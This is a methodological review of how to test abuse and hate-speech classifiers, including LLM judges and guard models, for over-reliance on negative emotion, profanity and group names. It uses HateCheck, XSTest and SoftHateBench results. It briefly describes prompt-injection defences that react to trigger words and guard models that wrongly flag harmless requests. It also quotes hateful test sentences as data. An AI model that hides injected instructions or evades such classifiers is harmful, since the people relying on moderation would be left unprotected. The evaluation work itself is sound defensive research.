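| All | 23 of 100 (23%) | 140 of 1,900 (7.4%) |

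Once swear words are taken into account, negative emotion makes no difference. The overall gap arises because 40% of the comments with negative emotion contain a swear word, compared with about 5% of the others. An evaluator can split the data this way only for accompanying features they think of.

Doubtful labels can raise the rate too, since comments with negative emotion are probably harder for people to judge. One remedy is to compare the classifier with a human. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) does this for the word "you", using 1.25 million news comments from the Civil Comments data. Among comments that most raters considered non-toxic, the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those with four or more. The rates for a single human rater were 6% and 10%. So comments that address someone are slightly harder for people too, but that explains little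 of the model's increase.

### From correlation to editing

Editing a text controls for accompanying features more directly. If the edit changes only the concept, any change in the score must come from the concept.

Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising as reply threads got deeper, while the raters' labels showed a slight fall. Yue edited comments to find out why. Deeper replies address someone more often, so the word "you" was a likely cause. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Rewriting "you" in the third person throughout a sample of about 60,000 comments removed two thirds of the false rise.

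Yue already suspected a particular word. UNMASK also automates the search for suspects:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. The software then merges near-duplicates.
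3. The software runs the rules on labelled texts and keeps those associated with a label. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it, and the association must be significant in two separate parts of the data. The ten best patterns go forward.
4. The screening test removes any pattern that doesn't raise the classifier's error rate.
5. GPT-4o makes small edits that remove the pattern from a text. The rule confirms that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being told the intended answer, to confirm that the right label hasn't changed. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
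6. A paired t-test compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edits. The pattern counts as used if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the p-value is below 0.01.

A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits. The right label was unchanged in 94, and the pattern was gone in 98.

### Correlations that a classifier does not use

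Ravuru and Srivastava first tested BERT and RoBERTa on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and ten passed the statistical filter. All ten also passed the screening test for both models, but editing the texts confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. One of the confirmed patterns was a negation word in the second sentence. Removing it lowered the probability of "contradiction" by an average of 7.9 percentage points.

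The test did not confirm that either model uses the pattern with the strongest correlation, in which the first sentence contains a word like "always" and the second a word like "never". The odds of a contradiction are ten times as high when this pattern is present. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The principle is sound, but this example is weak evidence for it because the test had only 27 edited pairs. The average fall was 7.4 points, almost as large as the fall for negation, which was confirmed with 421 pairs. They estimate that a test this small had about a one in three chance of detecting the effect. A better example is a pattern that combines words such as "there" or "is" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second. Removing it clearly affected BERT but had almost no effect on RoBERTa, with 78 pairs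 for each.

On the Civil Comments data, all ten surviving patterns affected both models. Six involved names of religious, ethnic or other identity groups. The others included insults such as "idiot" and, as in Yue's study, frequent use of "you". Removing a pattern lowered BERT's toxicity score by 24 to 67 percentage points. These figures are upper limits, because GPT-4o removed all the patterns in a comment at once. When it removed them one at a time, nine still had a significant effect on BERT, but interjections did not.

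Sentiment gave the opposite result. In two collections of film reviews, the surviving patterns were lists of words such as "terrible" and "superb", and the odds of the matching label were about five times as high when these words were present. The edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns that had enough texts to test, and the average shift was below one percentage point in both collections. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because reviews express their label through sentiment words. They tested only BERT here, with a single training run.

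### Which texts to edit

Despite the sentiment result, the classifier may still rely on sentiment words. Each edited review had to keep its label, so a negative review still had to express a negative opinion in some other way. A classifier that called a review negative whenever it contained any of a hundred negative words might barely change its predictions when an edit removed one of them. The test can detect dependence on particular words, but not on negative sentiment in general.

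A related problem is that any test for false sufficiency can end up measuring something closer to necessity. In the language inference tests, Ravuru and Srivastava edited texts from the class associated with the pattern. If the score falls although the right label hasn't changed, the classifier needed the pattern to recognise that label. An abuse classifier could pass such a test by recognising abuse without negative emotion, and still flag every harmless text that contains negative emotion.

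To test for false sufficiency, the evaluator should edit harmless texts. For example, "Teachers were infuriated by the injustice" can become "Teachers were informed of the injustice", and both versions are harmless. Abusive texts are harder to edit, because removing the disgust from "Immigrants are disgusting" usually removes the abuse as well. Negative emotion is evidence of abuse, so some drop in the score after the edit is reasonable. The evaluator should therefore count the harmless texts that the classifier flags before the edit but not after it, at the thresholds people use.

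It is better to replace an emotion word with a neutral word than with another emotion word. Changing "infuriated" to "delighted", for example, removes one emotion and adds another, so a fall in the score could come from either change.

### Whether a rule can capture negative emotion

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method can't find shortcuts based on meaning, topic or style, because nobody can write these as an exact rule. A rule for negative emotion would have to be a list of words. It would match "disgusting" but miss "I cried in the car after every shift", and it couldn't tell who feels the emotion.

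Even negation, which is much easier to list, is sometimes missed. In UNMASK's printed example, the original sentence uses "no one knows" about a style of building, and the edited version uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. The rule's list of 21 negation words includes "not" and "can't" but not "cannot" or "unknown", so it counts the negation as removed when a reader would see that it is still there. GPT-4o's instructions forbid swapping in synonyms, but the rule can't enforce this.

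A language model can replace the rule. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) have a model mark which concepts a text contains before and after each edit. They accept the edit only if the intended concept has changed and at most one or two others have. Otherwise the model tries again, up to five times. They want to map how a model organises concepts, so the model under study does the marking. A test for over-reliance should use a different model, because a classifier that confuses emotion with abuse might also confuse them when marking the texts.

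Language models can catch most failed edits, but they can also reject many correct ones. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compared two language-model judges with human labels on 529 edits of restaurant reviews. The judges rejected 84% of the failed edits, and 94% of the edits they accepted were correct. But they also rejected half of the correct edits. If they reject edits of complicated texts more often, the remaining pairs will show less about how the classifier behaves on those texts.

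It is also hard to remove abuse from a text while keeping its emotion. In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025), a language model rewrote toxic sentences to be civil but keep their emotional tone. Annotators accepted 482 rewrites unchanged, corrected 1,085, and discarded another 2,856 cases as too toxic. Producing harmless texts with negative emotion this way will probably require many corrections.

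### Correcting for imperfect edits

A language model that rewrites a text tends to change more than it should. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever change it has been asked to make. They therefore have the model rewrite the text twice, first removing the concept and then putting it back, and compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original.

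For example, a harmless angry comment might score 0.80, a rewrite without the anger 0.35, and a second rewrite with the anger restored 0.60. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.45 for anger, but comparing the two rewrites gives 0.25. The remaining 0.20 comes from other changes, such as corrected spelling.

Reber and colleagues tested the correction on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that began with one. With a single rewrite, the estimate showed a false effect that grew with the number of typos, while with the double rewrite it stayed close to zero. They designed the method for models that score chatbot answers, but it also worked on a sentiment classifier.

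The correction assumes that the unwanted changes are the same in both directions, which may not be true for emotion. A model may delete swear words when asked to remove anger and insert them when asked to add it. The two versions would then differ in profanity as well as anger, and rewriting twice would not remove that difference.

The size of the shift also depends on whether the evaluator measures it in logits or probabilities. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) averages the change in the logit. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 is only four percentage points but 1.65 on the logit scale, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 is ten points but only 0.41. Using the logit reveals influence on texts that the classifier scores very confidently, but the probability is closer to what affects decisions. In the paper's mathematical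 model, a shortcut shifts every text's logit by the same amount. That suits an irrelevant feature, but the effect of negative emotion should depend on the context, so an evaluator should look at the spread of the shifts as well as their average.

Accuracy on edited pairs can add little to what accuracy on the separate texts already shows. On a published collection of such pairs, Wang and Song found that the share of pairs a model got entirely right was almost exactly the product of its accuracies on the two kinds of text. One model scored 95.5% on one kind and 92.0% on the other, which predicts 87.9% for pairs, and it scored 87.7%. They also found 83 texts, edited from negative to positive, that all four of their models misclassified. The models' explanations cited leftover negativity or sarcasm, so some of these errors may be due to poor editing.

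### Matching texts instead of rewriting them

Testers can also pair each text with the most similar existing text that differs in the concept. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with edits by language models. They generated job applications, medical posts and interviews with nurses from explicit causal models, so they knew how each text would have read if one concept had been different. The best of the matching methods had an average error of 0.34, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.55 for the edits.

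Edits had done better than matching on an earlier benchmark, in which people wrote the reference texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit, which is different from predicting a change's consequences. In the job applications they study, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience. Someone testing for over-reliance on negative emotion wants to hold such consequences fixed, so the result from Toker and colleagues counts less against edits here than it first appears.

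Matching is still useful because it controls for more accompanying features than screening does and requires no rewriting. An evaluator can pair each harmless comment that contains negative emotion with the most similar harmless comment that doesn't, and compare their scores. This works only if the collection is large enough to contain close matches.

### Necessity and sufficiency of a single word

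The local scores of Balkır and colleagues, introduced earlier, also rely on changing texts, but they measure the influence of one word. A language model replaces that word to estimate its necessity, and replaces the words around it to estimate its sufficiency. The sufficiency estimate gives the most weight to versions that keep little of the original text besides that word.

Balkır's team trained the gap-filling model only on harmless texts, because otherwise it might complete a sentence about women with something hateful. The classifier would then be right to flag the result, and the word "women" would wrongly appear sufficient to trigger the flag.

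They trained six BERT classifiers, one on hate speech labels and one on broader abuse labels for each of three datasets. They then calculated scores for "women" and "Muslims" in hateful HateCheck sentences that the classifiers had labelled correctly. The table compares the average sufficiency for each group with the share of 45 neutral and positive sentences about that group that each classifier flagged.

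| Training data and label | "Women": sufficiency | "Women": harmless flagged | "Muslims": sufficiency | "Muslims": harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

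"Muslims" was close to sufficient in five of the six classifiers, and those five flagged at least 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims. In all five, "women" had a lower sufficiency score than "Muslims", and the classifier made fewer errors on harmless sentences about women. The sufficiency scores were calculated only from hateful sentences, but they indicated how the classifiers would treat harmless ones.

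SHAP, a popular method that gives each word a single importance score, did not reveal some of these differences. It gave "Muslims" nearly the same score in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), although the Founta classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and the Davidson classifier only 22%.

In one printed example, "These women disgust me so much", the word "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 for the Founta hate classifier. When "Muslims" replaced "women", its necessity fell to 0.20, because the group name was enough by itself for a hate prediction. The sufficiency of "disgust" was below 0.4 in both sentences. This is only one sentence and one classifier, but it illustrates how reliance on a group name can hide a classifier's use of emotion.

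Negative emotion is often spread over several words, so the score for any one of them may be too low. An evaluator could adapt the method by keeping all the emotion words and replacing everything else with harmless text. The share of these texts that the classifier flags would directly estimate how close the concept comes to being sufficient for a flag. A person would have to check that the texts are harmless, since a sentence built around "disgusting" can easily turn out abusive. Balkır and colleagues also found that the replacements tended to get worse as their number grew.

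### Choosing a method

The table compares these methods with the challenge set and TCAV.

| Method | Labels needed | Access to the model | What a bad result suggests | Main way of going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge set | New texts with checked labels | Scores | The classifier separates abusive from harmless texts poorly when both contain the concept | The halves differ in more than context, or the classifier fails for another reason |
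| TCAV | None, but a word list for the concept | Internal representations and gradients | A small step towards the concept raises the abuse logit steeply | The CAV represents something else, or context can still override the concept |
| Screening | Existing labels, and marks for the concept | Predicted labels | The classifier flags harmless texts more often if they contain the concept | An accompanying feature causes the errors |
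| Edited texts | A check that each edit keeps the right label | Scores | Changing the concept changes the score of an otherwise similar text | The edit changes other things too |
| Word-level necessity and sufficiency | Harmless texts to train the gap-filling model | Predicted labels | The label depends on one word, or one word is enough for it | The concept is spread over several words, or the replacements are unnatural |

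Screening and editing work well together. In the example at the start of this section, the classifier flagged 23 harmless comments that contained negative emotion. The evaluator could write three new versions of each: one that replaces the emotion but keeps any swear words, one that removes the swear words but keeps the emotion, and a paraphrase that keeps both. That makes at most 69 short texts, few enough for a person to check by hand. The paraphrase is needed because the evaluator chose these comments for their high scores, so almost any rewriting will bring some of them below the threshold. If replacing the emotion brings many more comments below the threshold than paraphrasing does, negative emotion is probably the cause. If removing the swear words has that effect instead, the cause is probably profanity.

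## Running the test on language models used as classifiers

A language model can classify texts without being trained on labelled examples of abuse. The user writes a prompt containing the task, the permitted labels and the text, and the model replies with a label. Some developers train guard models, which are language models that screen users' messages to another model and that model's replies.

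The challenge set can stay the same, but the classifier now includes the prompt, the definition in it, the setting that controls randomness, and the rule for turning the reply into a label. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, which used a fairly random setting, Flan-T5 gave the same answer in all three runs for only about 75% of HateCheck cases. Mistral refused to answer so often that the team restricted its output to the permitted labels. An evaluator should keep all these choices constant, report them, and count refusals separately from errors.

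### Getting a score

A threshold sweep needs a score, and a language model's reply is a word. If the evaluator can see the model's internal numbers, the score can come from the logits of the two possible answers. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, use the formula

score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)),

where z_unsafe and z_safe are the logits of the words "unsafe" and "safe". Only the difference between them matters. A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.5, 3 gives 0.95, and 6 gives 0.998, so scores bunch up near 0 and 1.

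The default threshold of 0.5 can be badly wrong for such scores. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) used the answer probabilities of Qwen3.5-2B, a small general-purpose model, to pick the likelier answer for each comment in a social media collection. This labelled almost every comment as hate. The macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels) was 0.220, lower than the 0.431 that labelling every comment non-hateful would have given. A higher threshold might have helped, but the researchers didn't test one.

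Many commercial models return only text, so the evaluator has to ask for a confidence. Wang and Song asked for a label, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a brief reason. The evaluator can use the confidence as the score when the label is "hateful" and one minus the confidence when it is "non-hateful". But if a model answers "hateful" with a confidence of 0.4, the score contradicts the label at a threshold of 0.5. Asking directly for the probability that the text is hateful avoids this problem.

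For outside testers, TCAV remains an option only for models with downloadable weights, which include many guard models.

### Four current models on HateCheck

In September 2026, Wang and Song ran four models from Chinese developers on all 3,728 HateCheck cases, with randomness set to zero.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Extra misses on statements about women (percentage points) | ROC AUC for spotting its own errors |
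|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 | 0.904 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 | 0.925 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 | not given |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 | 0.778 |

These accuracies are high, but MiniMax still labelled 27 of the 173 texts that quote hate in order to oppose it as hateful. Its explanations described the texts as quoting someone but still listed the derogatory phrase as objectionable. The errors were spread evenly across groups, so the group names probably didn't cause them. This is the study's closest example of over-reliance, although the feature involved is a derogatory phrase, not negative emotion in general.

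The third column compares statements that differ only in the group they name. For each hateful template, Wang and Song subtracted the average error on the other six groups from the error on women, then averaged the differences over 325 templates. The 95% intervals were 5.4 to 11.2 points for Hy4 and 2.3 to 6.6 for DeepSeek. An excess of 8.3 points for one group in seven adds only about 1.2 points to the overall miss rate, so it barely shows in balanced accuracy.

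Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women. Nine had altered spelling, and eight expressed negative emotion, the largest category among the rest. For example, Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" non-hateful, describing it as personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence about trans people hateful. In 22 of the 30 templates that Wang and Song compared, Hy4 described the missed statement as personal or as not targeting a group, but cited protected status when explaining its label for another group's version. The pattern is consistent, though a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

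The model detects the emotion but gives it too little weight, which is the opposite of over-reliance. The evaluator can't distinguish the two faults from the false sufficiency score alone, so they need both error rates for each group.

An apparent bias can also shrink when the statements compared have identical wording. GLM flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identically worded statements, its rate for black people was only 3.6 percentage points higher. Eight of the 13 non-hateful statements about black people that it flagged used reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

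### What stated confidence does to a threshold sweep

The last column of the table gives the probability that a wrong answer came with lower confidence than a right one. For GLM this is 0.925, so its confidence would be quite useful for deciding which texts a person should review. MiniMax's confidence would be much less useful, because 84% of its errors came with a confidence of at least 0.9.

Moving the threshold can't correct most of those errors. After conversion, a harmless text that MiniMax confidently calls hateful has a score of at least 0.9, and a hateful text that it confidently calls harmless has a score of at most 0.1. Both texts are misclassified at every threshold between 0.1 and 0.9. If a model with this pattern misclassifies 5% of texts at a threshold of 0.5, it will misclassify at least 4.2% at every threshold in that range. The accuracy-threshold curve will be almost flat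 there because few texts have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

Stated confidence also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models give identical labels on a balanced set at a threshold of 0.5, and 95% of those labels are correct. One model always states a confidence of 0.95 and the other always states 0.75. Their false sufficiency scores are 0.095 and 0.275, and the difference comes only from their stated confidence. Error rates at the threshold in use are a safer basis for comparing models scored this way.

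### Errors that come from the definition

All four models misclassified the same 26 HateCheck cases. Wang and Song estimate that there would have been about three such cases if the models' errors had been independent within each kind of test. Twenty-four of the 26 are abuse of individuals or of targets that HateCheck doesn't count as protected, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels these 24 non-hateful, but the models evidently use a broader definition of hate, so these errors are not evidence of over-reliance.

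One remedy is to put the definition in the prompt, which Wang and Song did for the 2,947 cases whose templates cover all seven groups. The excess misses for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition lists national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 applied it literally. All of these cases name a group, so the experiment doesn't show whether the definition would have corrected the 24 errors above.

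Paschalides and colleagues found similarly mixed effects on four datasets. Adding a dataset's own definition and label descriptions changed between 2.8% and 28% of the predictions of the six systems they studied most closely. Across 28 comparisons, which also included a guard-like moderation model, agreement with the dataset's labels improved significantly in eight and worsened significantly in eight. The other 12 comparisons were inconclusive.

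Adding a definition to the prompt can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Llama-3 wrongly flagged 48% of harmless texts that resemble hate when the prompt had no definition, and 67% when the definition listed protected characteristics and said that hate can be implicit. A definition that excluded attacks on someone's personality or opinions lowered Mistral's error rate on the same texts from 35% to 23%, but raised the share of misspelled hate it missed from 21% to 29%. Testers therefore have to run the challenge set with the exact prompt the classifier will use.

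### Counter-speech in smaller open models

The same study tested three small open models released between 2022 and 2024. All three had their highest error rate on counter-speech that quotes hate. The next table gives the percentage of texts the models labelled correctly, averaged over all the definitions tried. The first two columns of figures show results for the tests that make up the challenge set from HateCheck.

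| Model | Hateful descriptions (F2) | Denunciations (F21) | Average of the two | Denunciations that quote hate (F20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 99.8 | 19.5 | 60 | 6.3 |
| Mistral | 77.9 | 57.9 | 68 | 23.4 |
| Flan-T5 | 92.9 | 31.1 | 62 | 15.2 |

Averages of 60% to 68% are only slightly better than the 57% to 59% that Perspective and the BERT models scored in the original tests. MiniMax, the weakest overall of the four 2026 models, got 84% of the quoting denunciations right, so models have improved a lot since.

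Other HateCheck tests can serve as controls. Llama-3 flagged 80% of the denunciations in F21 but only 8% of neutral statements that mention a group, so group names alone don't explain its errors. It also flagged only 4% of abuse aimed at objects, such as complaints about landfill sites, so hostile words alone don't explain them either. Llama-3 seems to react to the combination of a protected group and hostile language, regardless of how they are used. Slurs and threats in F21 may account for part of the error rate on that test.

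### Commercial moderation services

Commercial services usually return scores, so you can sweep the threshold without access to their weights. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. Each service returns scores for several categories, so the team used the highest score among the categories that best matched each dataset's label. This rule is reasonable for a challenge set too.

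They reported ROC AUC next to accuracy, which helps show whether low accuracy comes from a poor threshold or a poor ranking of the texts. Perspective's accuracy was 61.6% on the collection of mostly implicit hate, but its ROC AUC was 82.9%. If the scores of hateful and harmless texts followed normal distributions with equal spread, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 75%, so much of the shortfall came from the threshold. Google's ROC AUC on HateXplain was 52.2%, which is close to guessing, and changing the threshold is unlikely to fix that.

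The team used SHAP, which needs only a model's scores, to find which words drove the errors. Identity terms and insults were prominent among the words that contributed most to false positives. The insults were "coward" for Amazon and Perspective, "traitor" for OpenAI, and "loser" for Microsoft and Perspective. These words are close to the concept of negative emotion, but their appearance in false positives doesn't show that they would be enough to trigger a flag in other texts.

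The team also read a sample of 928 false positives and classified 6% to 9% of each service's errors as counter-speech. These percentages don't measure how often a service misjudges counter-speech. Counter-speech may be rare in the datasets, so a service could misjudge most of it and still have a low percentage. Measuring the error rate on counter-speech requires a set with enough of it, such as HateCheck.

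Most of the services didn't disclose which model version they were using. Hartmann's team repeated two of their three experiments a few months later and got consistent results. Anyone who tests a commercial service should record the date and keep the texts for a rerun.

### Guard models and alarming words

A guard model's positive label is usually "unsafe", which covers requests for help with violence or crime as well as hate. The equivalent of a harmless text with negative emotion is therefore a harmless request that contains an alarming word, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. XSTest, a test set from 2024, contains many such requests.

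Guard models do well on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its model, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless requests, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a lower rate for a later model, LR-Guard. But success on XSTest is weak evidence that a guard model would handle sentences that only report an insult, such as "my manager called me pathetic". The insult there keeps its usual meaning, whereas "kill" has a different meaning in "kill a process", and a model can learn that meaning from the neighbouring word.

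In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) gave several guard models an XSTest request for a fictional character's credit card details, revealing it a little at a time. The phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdict despite the fictional context, and moving it within the sentence could reverse the decision. They attribute this to the training objective, which rewards only the final verdict and so lets a model rely on any feature that separates the two classes. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, instead estimates how probable the text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, and compares the two. It wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts with alarming cues than the models they compared it with.

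*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) studies defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. It compares how often a defence rejects harmless inputs with and without trigger words, a control that a false positive rate on XSTest lacks. The paper attributes the difference solely to the trigger words, but as with screening, something that accompanies those words could also be responsible.

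Ding and colleagues tested how well a guard model performs when an operator moves its threshold to suit a different policy. They had people sort 2,000 prompts into five levels of severity, from benign to extreme. Under the strict policy, every prompt that isn't benign is unsafe, while under the loose one only the top two levels are. With a threshold tuned separately for each policy, Qwen3Guard, a current guard model, had an F1 score of 83.0 under the strict policy, 75.2 under a moderate one and 67.1 under the loose one.

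Part of this fall occurs because half of the prompts are unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter are under the loose one, and F1 tends to fall when positives are rarer. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 66.7 under the strict policy and 40.0 under the loose one. (Llama Guard 3 scored exactly 66.7 under the strict policy, so its tuned threshold probably flagged everything.) Still, a model that Ding's team trained to predict severity fell only from 84.0 to 78.3 on the same prompts. A model trained on two labels estimates how likely a text is to be unsafe, which is a poor guide to how serious the text is. Mild or harmless texts that contain a strong cue may therefore still be flagged when its threshold is raised.

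Reliance on hostile words also makes classifiers miss hateful posts. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) rewrote hateful posts as calm arguments about safety or tradition that lead to the same conclusion. The average detection rate across 12 classifiers, language models and guard models fell from 76.8% for the original posts to 43.5% for the rewritten ones, and to 21.2% for the most veiled versions. For ShieldGemma, the figures were 82.2%, 61.1% and 10.7%. Human checkers accepted only 64% of the most veiled versions as hateful, so even an ideal classifier would have flagged well under 100% of them. Still, the models seem to need overt hostility to recognise hate. The benchmark's main test contains no harmless texts, so it can't show whether overt hostility is also sufficient for the models to flag a text.

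### Understanding or familiarity

HateCheck has been public since 2021, so a language model could score high on it because its cases were in the training data. Paschalides and colleagues measured macro-F1 scores of 0.976 and 0.974 on HateCheck for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. On three other collections, the models' scores ranged from 0.677 to 0.897.

The gap could also arise because HateCheck's texts are short and its labels unusually clear, while the other collections contain real posts, disputed labels or sentences people wrote to fool classifiers. Those collections are also public, so exposure alone wouldn't explain why HateCheck scores are higher. Paschalides and colleagues say only that prior exposure is uncertain.

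*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* suggests that HateCheck may have leaked into Llama-3's training data, because the model did best on it when the prompt gave no definition. But Llama-3 also did best without a definition on a collection of real comments, which suggests that it generally does better without one. It also misclassified 94% of the denunciations that quote hate speech, which would be odd if it had memorised their labels. There were also sentences on which all four 2026 models contradicted the published label. These results are evidence against wholesale recall, but they don't rule out that exposure to HateCheck's sentence patterns made similar sentences easier to classify.

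*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to label texts written by other language models. GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 86.4% of an existing collection and on 87.6% of 900 texts from a new one. On the new texts, it labeled 58 non-hateful texts hateful and 19 hateful texts non-hateful, mostly because there were many more non-hateful texts. The published precision and recall imply that it missed about 8% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged about 9% of the rest. This result is mildly reassuring, but the texts weren't built to contain negative emotion under both labels, so they test over-reliance only incidentally.

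The evaluator could get a clearer answer by writing new texts of the same kinds as HateCheck's, having annotators confirm that they are equally easy to label, and comparing each model's accuracy on the old and new sets. A model that has learned the task should do about equally well on both. To have a four in five chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 96% to 90%, the evaluator needs about 280 independent texts in each set. Each should come from a different template, since versions that differ only in the group name add little.

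Some of the new texts should keep a familiar wording but reverse the label. For example, "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting" is harmless, but "Nobody can stop me calling immigrants disgusting" is hateful. A model that has learned to associate the old wording with "non-hateful" will tend to miss the second sentence. It might also miss it because it treats any phrase about calling people disgusting as an objection, so the evaluator should include plain paraphrases too. Poor results on both the reversed texts and the paraphrases would suggest that the model is familiar with the old wording, while poor results on the reversed texts alone would suggest that it relies on a stock phrase. The set should stay unpublished. Its first run on a commercial service is the most trustworthy, because the provider may keep the texts and train on them.
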